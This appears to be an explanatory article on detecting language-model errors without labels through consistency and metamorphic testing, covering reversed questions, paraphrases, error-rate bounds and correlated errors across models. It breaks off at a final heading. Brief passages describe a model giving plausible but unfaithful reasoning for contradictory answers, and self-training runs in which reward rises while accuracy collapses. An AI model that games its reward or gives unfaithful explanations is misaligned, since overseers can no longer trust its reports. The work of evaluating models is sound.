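# Consistency and Metamorphic Probes: Detecting Language Model Errors Without Labels

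## Checking answers against each other when no answer key exists

A consistency probe checks a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that generates text in reply to a question) for errors by comparing its answers with each other. The tester asks the model questions whose correct answers must have a known relationship, and reports an error when the model's answers don't have it. Nobody needs to know the correct answers. The method comes from software engineering, where it has been called metamorphic testing since 1998.

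Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and the model answered No. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, and the model again answered No. Unless the two places share a latitude, one of them is south of the other, so a reader can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing where either place is. The reader needs an atlas only to find out which one. The Ajay is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the second answer is wrong.

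The model's written reasoning looked plausible both times. It compared hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it dropped that comparison and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues ran 4,834 such reversed pairs, on subjects including geography, film release dates and book lengths. The share of pairs they flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They flagged a pair only if the model did far better on one version than on the other and the failure matched a general lean towards Yes or No on that kind of question, so the figures exclude contradictions without that pattern.

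### Where labels run out

A label is the known correct answer to a question. Evaluators ordinarily collect questions with labels and count how many of a model's answers match, which works well as long as labels are available.

Software engineers faced the problem of missing answer keys long before language models existed. They call any procedure that tells correct output from incorrect output a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's output is correct when no one has the right answer to compare it with. If a program has neither a formal specification nor an automatic check, a person has to inspect the outputs one by one, and the cost of that work limits how much testing gets done.

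The problem is worse for language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that text to test them on is nearly free, while human labels are scarce and expensive. They also note that many organisations now run private models tuned to their own needs. These organisations have plenty of questions from their users but no answer key for them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that many tasks have several acceptable answers, so even a paid labeller supplies only one of them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TTRL* that as tasks grow in number and difficulty, labelling on the scale that training requires becomes impractical.

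For some tasks, no amount of money or time would produce a label. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines three: evaluating chess positions, forecasting, and making legal judgments. Chess engines play far better than people, so people can't tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts further crimes, nobody ever learns whether the suspect would have committed them.

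An amateur can check a chess engine for consistency, because turning or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that scores each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). When the board was turned or reflected, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The larger changes are rare, but each is a serious misjudgment by an engine too strong for any human to correct.

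### Metamorphic testing

In the technical report *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) noted that testers studied the tests a program failed and set aside the ones it passed, although a program with a hidden bug passes many tests. They proposed making use of a passed test by deriving a new input from it and comparing the two outputs.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. Chen and colleagues wrote a version with one faulty line, which returned a distance of 34 for a small network, a figure that would have been hard to check on a large one. Rerunning the program with the endpoints swapped, and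 on the two parts of the route separately, exposed the fault.

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, use an even shorter example. Is −0.5365 the right value for sin(12)? Hardly anyone can tell by looking. But for every x,

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x),$$

so a correct program must return the same number, up to rounding, for 12 and for π − 12. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for the one and −0.5211 for the other. Then at least one output is wrong, and the tester has found this out without knowing the sine of anything. A pass is worth much less. A program that adds 0.1 to every sine is wrong everywhere and satisfies the equation everywhere.

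Numerical programmers had used identities of this sort before 1998. According to Segura and colleagues, the report extended the idea from identities to relations of any kind, including inequalities. In their search engine example, adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation whatever the true counts are.

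A metamorphic relation, then, is a rule stating that if inputs are related in one way, the correct outputs must be related in another. Cho and colleagues express it as an if-then statement. For two inputs, x and x′, it is

$$R_{\text{in}}(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Here f stands for the system that the tester is checking, $R_{\text{in}}$ for the relation between the two inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ for the relation between the two outputs. The original question is the source input, and the question that the tester derives from it is the follow-up input. In the Gemini example the source input is the first question, the follow-up input is the same question with the places swapped, and the output relation is that the answers must differ.

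Under a difference relation, the answer must change, as when a yes-or-no question is negated. Under an invariance relation, it must stay the same. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, which should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. Most of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected for language tasks are of these two types, which they call "difference" and "equivalence". A relation can also be an inequality between two numbers. For example, Fluri and colleagues observed that a model which gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

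The violation rate is the share of tested groups of questions whose answers break the relation. Each genuine violation contains at least one wrong answer, so the violation rate gives a lower bound on the number of errors, but a violation alone does not show which answer is wrong. If the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the title and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, the first forecast may be too high, the second too low, or both.

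A reported violation can be a false alarm, meaning that no answer is wrong, usually because the follow-up input did not satisfy the relation. In the route-finding test, one-way streets can make the distance there differ from the distance back, so Chen and colleagues ruled out the swap for networks that have them. Exceptions are harder to spot in language, because rewording a question can slightly change its meaning. Arcuschin and colleagues had to remove comparisons in which answering No to both versions would not be a contradiction.

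### Accuracy and two kinds of consistency

The word "consistent" has two meanings in this field, and neither of them is "correct". Four questions about the same two places are enough to pull the meanings apart:

1. Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro? (No)
2. Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River? (Yes)
3. Is the Ajay River north of the Salar de Arizaro? (Yes)
4. Is the Salar de Arizaro north of the Ajay River? (No)

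Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels in brackets. Consistency over repeated samples is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Answers can vary because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Consistency across related questions means that the answers to different questions fit together. In this example, four hypothetical models each answer every question ten times.

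| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Accuracy | Same answer on repetition | Usual answers fit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No | 100% | always | yes |
| B | No | No | No | No | 50% | always | no |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0% | always | yes |
| D | No (7 of 10) | Yes (7 of 10) | Yes (7 of 10) | No (7 of 10) | 70% | 7 times in 10 | yes |

Model B is biased toward answering No. Swapping the two places in a question exposes this bias at once, while repeating the question never does. Model C has the two places reversed but answers consistently, so none of these comparisons can distinguish it from model A. To detect the error, the tester needs a label or a further question on which the mistake produces a contradiction. Model D's answers vary between samples, though its most frequent answer to each question is correct. A tester who took only one answer to each question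 would find all four of D's answers consistent only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.25, if the samples are independent), and could easily mistake random variation for a stable contradiction.

Over 200 samples of each question in the real pair, Gemini answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Repetition alone would have shown that the first answer was very steady and the second rather shaky. The tester can see that the two usual answers contradict each other only by comparing them.

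More recent models also show the gap between accuracy and coherence. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions, each a base question with four logical or grammatical rewrites. For example, one rewrite adds a double negation to the question of whether cats are mammals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. Their "family consistency" is a strict form of accuracy, because every answer in the family has to match its label. Model C would score zero on it without ever contradicting itself. Still, testing only the base questions would have made GPT-5.4-mini look nearly perfect.

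### Training without labels

Model C becomes a practical worry when a model learns from its own answers. Self-training means training a model on data or rewards derived from its own outputs. In one common version, the operator takes a batch of unlabelled questions and samples many answers to each from the model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 16 questions at a time and 32 answers per question. The most frequent answer to each question becomes the pseudo-label, which the training procedure treats as correct. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each sampled answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for every other answer. A training step then makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the operator repeats the procedure with the updated model, whose votes supply the next pseudo-labels.

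Zuo and colleagues used this kind of loop to raise the score of a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, without showing it any correct answers. But in some of the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward climbed, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in all but one of the models tested. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when this kind of training works.

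Shafayat and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on a small labelled set during training and stopping when it peaks. This is good advice for anyone who has labels, but people turn to self-training largely because they lack them. Without labels, an operator sees mainly the reward, which measures agreement. Models A, B and C would all receive the full reward on all four geography questions. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that a wrong majority is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision, and that a decisive one may look highly reliable. Taking more votes does not help. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, the probability of error is 60% for a single answer, 79% for the majority of 15 independent answers, and 85% for the majority of 25.

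To learn whether other label-free signals would warn this operator, researchers compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at given points in training. They usually measure accuracy with pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over questions. Zuo and colleagues estimate it by sampling 16 answers to each question and taking the fraction that are correct. The usual measure for a detector of wrong answers is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Both measures require labels, so researchers have to test a label-free probe on questions that have an answer key, hiding the key from the probe and using it only to grade the result. Applying that result to questions nobody can grade requires assuming that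 the model goes wrong there in much the same way.

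## What an inconsistency proves about the error rate

With a little arithmetic, a count of contradictions gives a lower bound on the number of wrong answers. Estimating the actual error rate is much harder, because two answers that agree can both be wrong, and the estimate depends on how often that happens.

### One violation, at least one error

Fluri and colleagues write the input and output relations of a metamorphic relation as two conditions that a person can check, P on the questions and Q on the answers. Whenever P holds of some questions, Q must hold of the true answers to them. In the river example, P has to include the condition that the two places lie at different latitudes. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

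$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

Whenever P holds, the true answers satisfy Q. So if P holds and the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong. This argument assumes nothing about the model, but it does require each question to have a true answer, even if nobody knows it.

Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to rules that have no exceptions, which they describe as favouring soundness over completeness. Every violation is then a real error, but the tester finds fewer errors. A single violation shows that a model breaks a rule, but for most rules it is hard to prove that no input would make the model do so. If the model chooses its words partly at random, a contradiction still shows an error in the particular answers it gave, even if the contradiction doesn't appear on the next run.

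### Adding up the errors

Suppose the tester asks N groups of k questions each, with no question in two groups, and the model violates the relation in a share v of the groups. Each of the vN violated groups contains at least one wrong answer. Because the groups don't overlap, these are all different answers. The model gave kN answers in total, so

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{vN}{kN} \;=\; \frac{v}{k}.$$

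For pairs, the error rate is at least v/2, where v is the violation rate. That rate alone can't establish a higher minimum, since the model may have made exactly one error in each violated group and none anywhere else.

With paraphrases, the tester can often prove more errors than with the general formula. Suppose the tester asks in five different wordings when a bridge opened, and gets 1931, 1931, 1931, 1932 and 1928. Only one year can be right, so at least two answers are wrong, whereas the general formula would have counted one. With m wordings, if the most common answer appears c times, at least m − c answers are wrong. The number of errors is smallest when the most common answer is correct, so the bound holds even when it isn't. If the bridge opened in 1928, four answers are wrong, and if it opened in 1940, all five are. The tester should leave out any wording that the model declined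 to answer, because declining doesn't contradict anything.

Groups that share questions need more care, because one wrong answer can cause several violations. Suppose a model answers Yes to all five of these questions about another bridge:

| Question | Clashes with |
|---|---|
| A. Did builders finish it before 1900? | B, C, D, E |
| B. Did builders finish it in 1931? | A, C |
| C. Did builders finish it in 1932? | A, B |
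| D. Was it still unfinished in 1910? | A |
| E. Did builders finish it after 1920? | A |

This is a graph with five points (the questions) and five lines (the clashes). If the bridge was finished in 1931, only the answers to A and C are wrong. The formula v/2 fails here because it treats the clashes as five separate pairs and so counts the answer to A four times. It would imply that at least half the answers are wrong, which means at least three of the five.

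The correct lower bound on the number of wrong answers is the size of the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set of questions that includes at least one from every violated group. This bound holds because the questions answered wrongly always form a hitting set. In this graph, A alone isn't a hitting set because B and C still conflict with each other, but A and C together are, so at least two answers are wrong. The actual number may be higher. For example, if the bridge dates from 1880, every answer except A is wrong.

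Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large graph. A tester can instead pick violated groups, no two of which share a question, and count them. Here A–D and B–C are two such pairs, which again gives a floor of two. On other graphs, this count may be lower than the size of the smallest hitting set, but it is never higher.

### A thousand questions and 180 clashes

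A tester asks a model 1,000 questions, each in its original wording and in one paraphrase, and the two answers contradict each other for 180 questions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 180 of the 2,000 answers (9%) are wrong.

If every paraphrase kept its meaning, the 9% is an exact floor for those 2,000 answers. Extending it to the larger stock of questions from which the tester drew the thousand brings in sampling error. A 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is

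$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{1000}} = 0.18 \pm 0.024,$$

which is 15.6% to 20.4%. Halving it gives 7.8% to 10.2% for the floor. The upper end is not a ceiling on the error rate, which may lie anywhere above the floor.

Suppose the tester reads a random 50 of the clashes and finds that in 20 of them the paraphrase had changed the question. If 40% of all the clashes are false alarms, 108 of the 180 are genuine and the floor drops to 5.4%. The 40% is a rough figure, and allowing for sampling error in both it and the clash rate gives an interval of about 4.0% to 6.8%. A false-alarm share this high doesn't require many bad paraphrases. If 5% of the 1,000 paraphrases changed the meaning and each of those produced a clash, they would account for 50 of the 180.

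The sample size in these formulas is the number of groups. Counting each group's members separately can overstate the evidence, especially when groups are large. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses and tested in two ways whether the judges' preference was statistically significant. On one set of 100 items, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating the 100 items as the observations gave 1.52. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first method found a significant difference. Similarly, ten paraphrases of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions.

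### What the floor does not cover

The 180 errors are among 2,000 answers. All of them may be in answers to the paraphrases, so the lower bound on errors for the 1,000 source questions alone is zero. The 9% applies to both wordings combined, so a user who asks only the original wording may see fewer errors.

The errors are sometimes concentrated in the follow-up questions, as they were in Gu and Chen's families of rewrites. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases, which they had filtered to remove any that changed the meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average score over all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower than its score on the original wording. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, no model lost more than 2.4 points.

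A model with zero violations can have any error rate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, illustrates the asymmetry with two experts taking the same test. If they disagree on a question, they can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, they could share any score from zero to perfect. The hypothetical model C, which had the two places reversed, scored zero.

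Some relations rule out the possibility that every answer is wrong. If exactly one of three statements is true and the model accepts exactly one, it has made either no errors or two. Even then, a consistent result applies only to the questions tested. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many chess failures by guided search as by random sampling, and they warn against taking a failure to find bugs as evidence that there are none.

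### From agreement to an estimate

To estimate the error rate itself, a tester has to account for the errors hidden among the answers that agree. Take two models answering yes-or-no questions. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of questions that each gets wrong, and $e_{12}$ the share that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the models agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Both are right on a share $1 - e_1 - e_2 + e_{12}$ of the questions, where the last term corrects for subtracting the shared errors twice. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives the agreement rate:

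$$a = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}.$$

This is an identity and holds for any two models, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, stresses. It also holds for one model answering source and follow-up questions, provided that the tester reverses one answer wherever the relation requires a difference. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{1-a}{2} + e_{12}.$$

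The left side is the average error rate. Since 1 − a is the violation rate v, the first term on the right is the floor v/2, and $e_{12}$ is the part of the average error rate that the comparison misses.

The 180 clashes in 1,000 pairs correspond to 82% agreement. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two error rates are equal, that figure is compatible with all of these cases:

| Share of questions both get wrong | Error rate of each | Situation |
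|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | errors never coincide |
| 1% | 10% | errors are independent |
| 21% | 30% | most errors coincide |
| 82% | 91% | every agreed answer is wrong |

If the errors are independent, $e_{12} = e_1 e_2$, so one answer being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. With equal error rates, the identity then becomes $0.82 = 1 - 2e + 2e^2$, which has two solutions, $e = 0.1$ and $e = 0.9$. Both fit because two models that are each wrong 90% of the time agree as often as two that are each wrong 10% of the time.

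Treating the agreement rate as accuracy also assumes something about shared errors, though less obviously. By the identity, the first model's accuracy equals the agreement rate only when exactly half of the second model's errors are shared. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a four-question example in which each model gets two questions right and the two agree on two. Agreement and accuracy are then both 50%, even though the second model does no better than chance.

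With two models, the tester has to assume that the error rates are equal, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Three models supply three agreement rates for three unknowns. Under independence the identity factorises,

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2),$$

and so

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so $1 - 2e_1 = 0.8$ and the first model errs on 10% of questions. The same calculation, still without an answer key, gives error rates of 20% for the second model and 30% for the third.

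Corrada-Emmanuel objects that $e_{12} = e_1 e_2$ is the wrong definition of independence, since errors should be independent among the questions whose true answer is Yes and, separately, among those whose true answer is No. The two definitions give different results when models are biased towards one answer. Suppose half the true answers are Yes. Two models get all of those right, but each wrongly answers Yes to 20% of the rest, independently of the other. Each has an error rate of 10%, and both are wrong on 2% of questions, twice what the product predicts. They agree on 84% of questions, and the simple formula gives an error rate of 8.8% for that level of agreement.

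*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this problem by estimating separate error rates for true Yes and true No answers. It proves that these estimates converge on the correct values as the number of questions grows. The proof assumes that there are at least three classifiers, that they are independent given the true answer, and that more than half of them do better than chance. The last assumption rules out the mirror-image solution, in which most classifiers do worse than chance.

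### Adding logical constraints

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used both agreement between classifiers and logical relations between questions. Two of their data sets came from NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a project whose classifiers decide whether a noun phrase names a city, a bird, a river and so on. Nothing is both a city and an animal, and every bird is an animal. If one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

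Their method estimates the true categories of each phrase and the error rate of each classifier in each category. Weighted rules connect these unknowns to the classifiers' outputs. One rule is that a classifier that isn't making an error gives the true answer. Another is that if a phrase is truly a city, a classifier that accepts it as a bird is making an error. Every statement takes a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false, and the program searches for the values that break the weighted rules least.

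The constraints also help distinguish a set of answers from its mirror image, in which every answer is reversed. Reversing the answers about "Lyon" would make it not a city but a bird, a fish, a mammal, a country, a lake and a river all at once, which the exclusion rule forbids. Agreement rates alone could not distinguish the reversed answers from the originals.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers. With seven mutually exclusive categories, their error estimates deviated from the true error rates by 0.152, compared with 0.260 for an earlier method that used only agreement rates. On a second set, which also had nested categories, the figures were 0.180 and 0.350. The absolute accuracy is unclear because they call the measure a mean but define it as a sum over the classifiers. The ranking scores reported beside it are too large to be means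 over six classifiers, which suggests it is a sum. In that case, 0.152 is about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, which fits their claim of estimates "within a few percent". If it is a mean, the deviation is about 15 points per classifier. The constraints can't explain all of the improvement, because the method also beat the agreement-rate method on two data sets that had no constraints.

### Why language models' errors coincide

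The classifiers in such a system can at least use different features of the same phrase. But a paraphrased question goes back to the same model, with the same gaps and misconceptions. If the model has learned the wrong year for a bridge, it will probably give that year however the tester words the question.

Faghih and colleagues' results show that the dependence is strong. They took the majority verdict over the wordings of each question. For GPT-4.1, this majority was correct on 38.4% of SimpleQA questions. If the wordings had been independent attempts, it would also have been correct on about 38% of the questions that the model failed in the original wording, but it was correct on only 7.2% of them. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the majority was correct on 75.1% of all questions and 13.5% of those the model failed in the original wording. These figures overstate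 the dependence somewhat, because the vote seems to include the original wording and a refusal counts as a failure.

If the TruthfulQA questions had been yes-or-no, the original answer and the majority would have agreed on about 92% of them. The independence formula gives an error rate of 4% for that level of agreement, but the real failure rate was about 24%.

Asking a different company's model is a limited check, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different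 developers and had different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

These percentages describe which wrong answer the models choose, but the agreement identity depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. Hossain and colleagues measured this for three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two models that each err on 30% of questions and both err on 21% have an error correlation of 0.57, so that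 line of the table describes an ordinary amount of overlap.

The term $e_{12}$ counts shared errors whatever their cause, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the models share them because the questions are hard. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap anyway. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for weaker models, the correlation among the frontier models they tested changed only from 0.465 to 0.467.

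In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the label. The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on 99.99% of those items, but the models were right on 90.9%. On the other 29 items, all nine models gave the same wrong answer, so no comparison between them could have flagged the errors.

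A weaker second model may be more informative than a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the weaker model also makes more errors of its own, and a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

Labeling a small number of pairs is more dependable, as Hossain and colleagues also recommend, and the agreement identity shows which pairs to label. When two yes-or-no answers genuinely clash, exactly one is wrong, so labeling them wouldn't change the error count. All the uncertainty is in the pairs that agree. In the example with 180 clashes, the tester could label a random 100 of the 820 agreeing pairs. If both answers are wrong in 20 of those, then $e_{12}$ is about 16% and the error rate is about 25%, with a margin of roughly six points either way. The clashes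 alone showed only that the error rate was at least 9%.

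## Metamorphic tests: writing relations, running them and counting false alarms

Testers can use a violation count to set a lower bound on the error rate only after removing false alarms. These can make up anywhere from none to most of the reported violations, depending on how the tester writes the follow-up inputs and compares the outputs.

### One test from start to finish

Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH, a tool that runs metamorphic tests on language models. One of its tests uses natural language inference, a standard task in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis. The model should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

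The tester first chooses a relation, in this case that paraphrasing the text must not change the answer, and then transforms the source input. LLMORPH changes the text but not the instructions, so a new answer can't be due to new instructions. Ordinary code makes simple changes, such as adding extra spaces or typing errors, while a language model writes the paraphrases.

The tester then has to check that the transformation had the intended effect. LLMORPH discards a pair that breaks a condition attached to the relation. For example, swapping two people reverses "parent of" but not "sibling of", so a metamorphic relation that expects a reversal applies only to relationships like "parent of". Paraphrases are harder to check, and Cho and colleagues relied on preliminary tests of the model that wrote them.

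When the tool ran both inputs through a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase. Comparing these outputs is easy because the task allows only three answers. For free text, LLMORPH uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are in meaning. LLMORPH treats the answers as the same if the score is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4.

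In the last step, triage, a person works out which answer, if either, is wrong. Here "neutral" was correct, because the hypothesis required the man in the premise to be performing and he could have been playing at home. GPT-4 got the original right and the paraphrase wrong, so a labelled test on the original alone would have missed the error.

### Half a million tests

To find relations, Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, 44 of which stated relations for language tasks. Those 44 papers yielded the catalogue of 191 relations, which covers 24 tasks. Many are invariance relations for changes such as a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others predict the direction in which the output should change. For example, adding emphatic adverbs to a review should strengthen its predicted sentiment. A few connect several outputs. If a tester splits a false news story into parts, for instance,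 a fake-news detector should label at least one part false.

They implemented 36 of the relations and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral. The source inputs were 1,000 examples from each of four labelled datasets: SQuAD2 (questions about a passage), SNLI (inference), SST2 (sentiment) and Re-DocRED (relationships between people or things named in a text). In 561,267 tests, the average violation rate was 18%. It was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. Rates varied much more between relations than between models, from 0% to 80%.

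The labels made it possible to compare the relations with ordinary testing:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

Cho and colleagues present the 11% as faults that labelled testing missed. That figure is a share of all tests rather than of failures, and it includes false alarms. The labels cover only the source inputs, so any real fault in this group is in the answer to a follow-up. The 27% is a larger problem for the method, because in those tests the model got the source question wrong and still satisfied the relation.

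The figures for each task also show how little a violation revealed about the original answer. These rates are approximate because they come from rounded shares:

| Task | Violations when source answer was right | Violations when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 13% |
| Inference | 18% | 21% |
| Sentiment | 27% | 28% |
| Relationships | 31% | 34% |

Within each task, the relations failed almost as often when the model had answered the source question correctly as when it had answered incorrectly, so a violation barely raised the probability that the original answer was wrong. One likely reason is that many follow-ups had missing or scrambled characters, which a model can misread even if it understood the original.

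### Where the false alarms came from

The researchers checked 937 violations by hand (their results section says 967) and judged about 62% of them genuine. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% is not the share of genuine cases among all violations. The rate was similar for the three models but varied widely between relations and tasks. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports false alarm rates of 0% to 70%.

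Bad transformations were the most common cause. A relation that introduces misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which few people could answer. A transformation can also suit one task and not another. Replacing "great" with "superb" shouldn't change the answer to most questions, but it may legitimately raise the sentiment score of a film review.

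Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. In question answering, 31% of them occurred because two ways of saying that the answer was unknown got a low similarity score. In the relationship task, 24% occurred because the model gave two different correct answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Cho and colleagues single out three relations that produced many violations and few false alarms. The first inserts words into the text, which should leave the answer unchanged. The second puts nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should make the sentiment stronger. The third swaps two entities, which should reverse the relationship. This third relation produced the 80% violation rate, but the researchers warn that their similarity score may reject valid answers in this task, so some of those violations may be false alarms.

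Repeating a test helps weed out false alarms from the comparison step, but not those caused by bad transformations. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violated tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the hand-checked cases, 21% of the genuine violations failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations, because a garbled question stays garbled on every run. At most 11% of the false alarms from the comparison step failed all ten times. For the remaining false alarms, Cho and colleagues suggest sorting violations by relation and by how far apart the two answers are, so that people read the most promising cases first.

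False alarms were already a problem before language models, with rates of up to 57% in metamorphic tests of translation, question answering and other language software. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, concludes that language models make the problem neither worse nor better.

### Newer models and logical rewrites

The three models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They gave each model some premises and a conclusion, and asked it to label the conclusion true, false or unknown.

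A common problem with substituting words is that it can change what a statement implies. "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but if a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows. A model that changes its answer to "unknown" is right, and the reported violation is a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by transforming a first-order logic version of each statement, using rules that can't change its meaning. First-order logic is a notation for words such as "and", "not" and "all". A language model then puts the result back into English. For example, "All social media applications have chat features or video features" becomes a statement that any given application either isn't a social media application or has at least one of those two features.

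On 3,091 pairs, the violation rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. The tasks and relations differ from those used to test GPT-4, so these rates don't show that newer models are less consistent than it was. Rewriting the conclusion led to the highest violation rate, 34% on average. One such rewrite adds "or five times five equals one", which makes no logical difference. The rate was 33% for replacing meaningful names with abstract symbols and 16% for changes such as rearranging or repeating premises.

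Here the relation failed more often when the source answer was wrong. Depending on the model, it failed in 29–50% of those pairs and in 17–22% of pairs with a correct source answer. But in 14–22% of all pairs, both answers were wrong and the relation held.

Zhou and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.38%, or 5 of the 360 violations they audited. GPT-5.4 screened all 360 first, and people read only the 54 it marked as suspicious. The count excludes any changes of meaning that GPT-5.4 missed, so the true rate may be higher.

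### Testing the model's own answer

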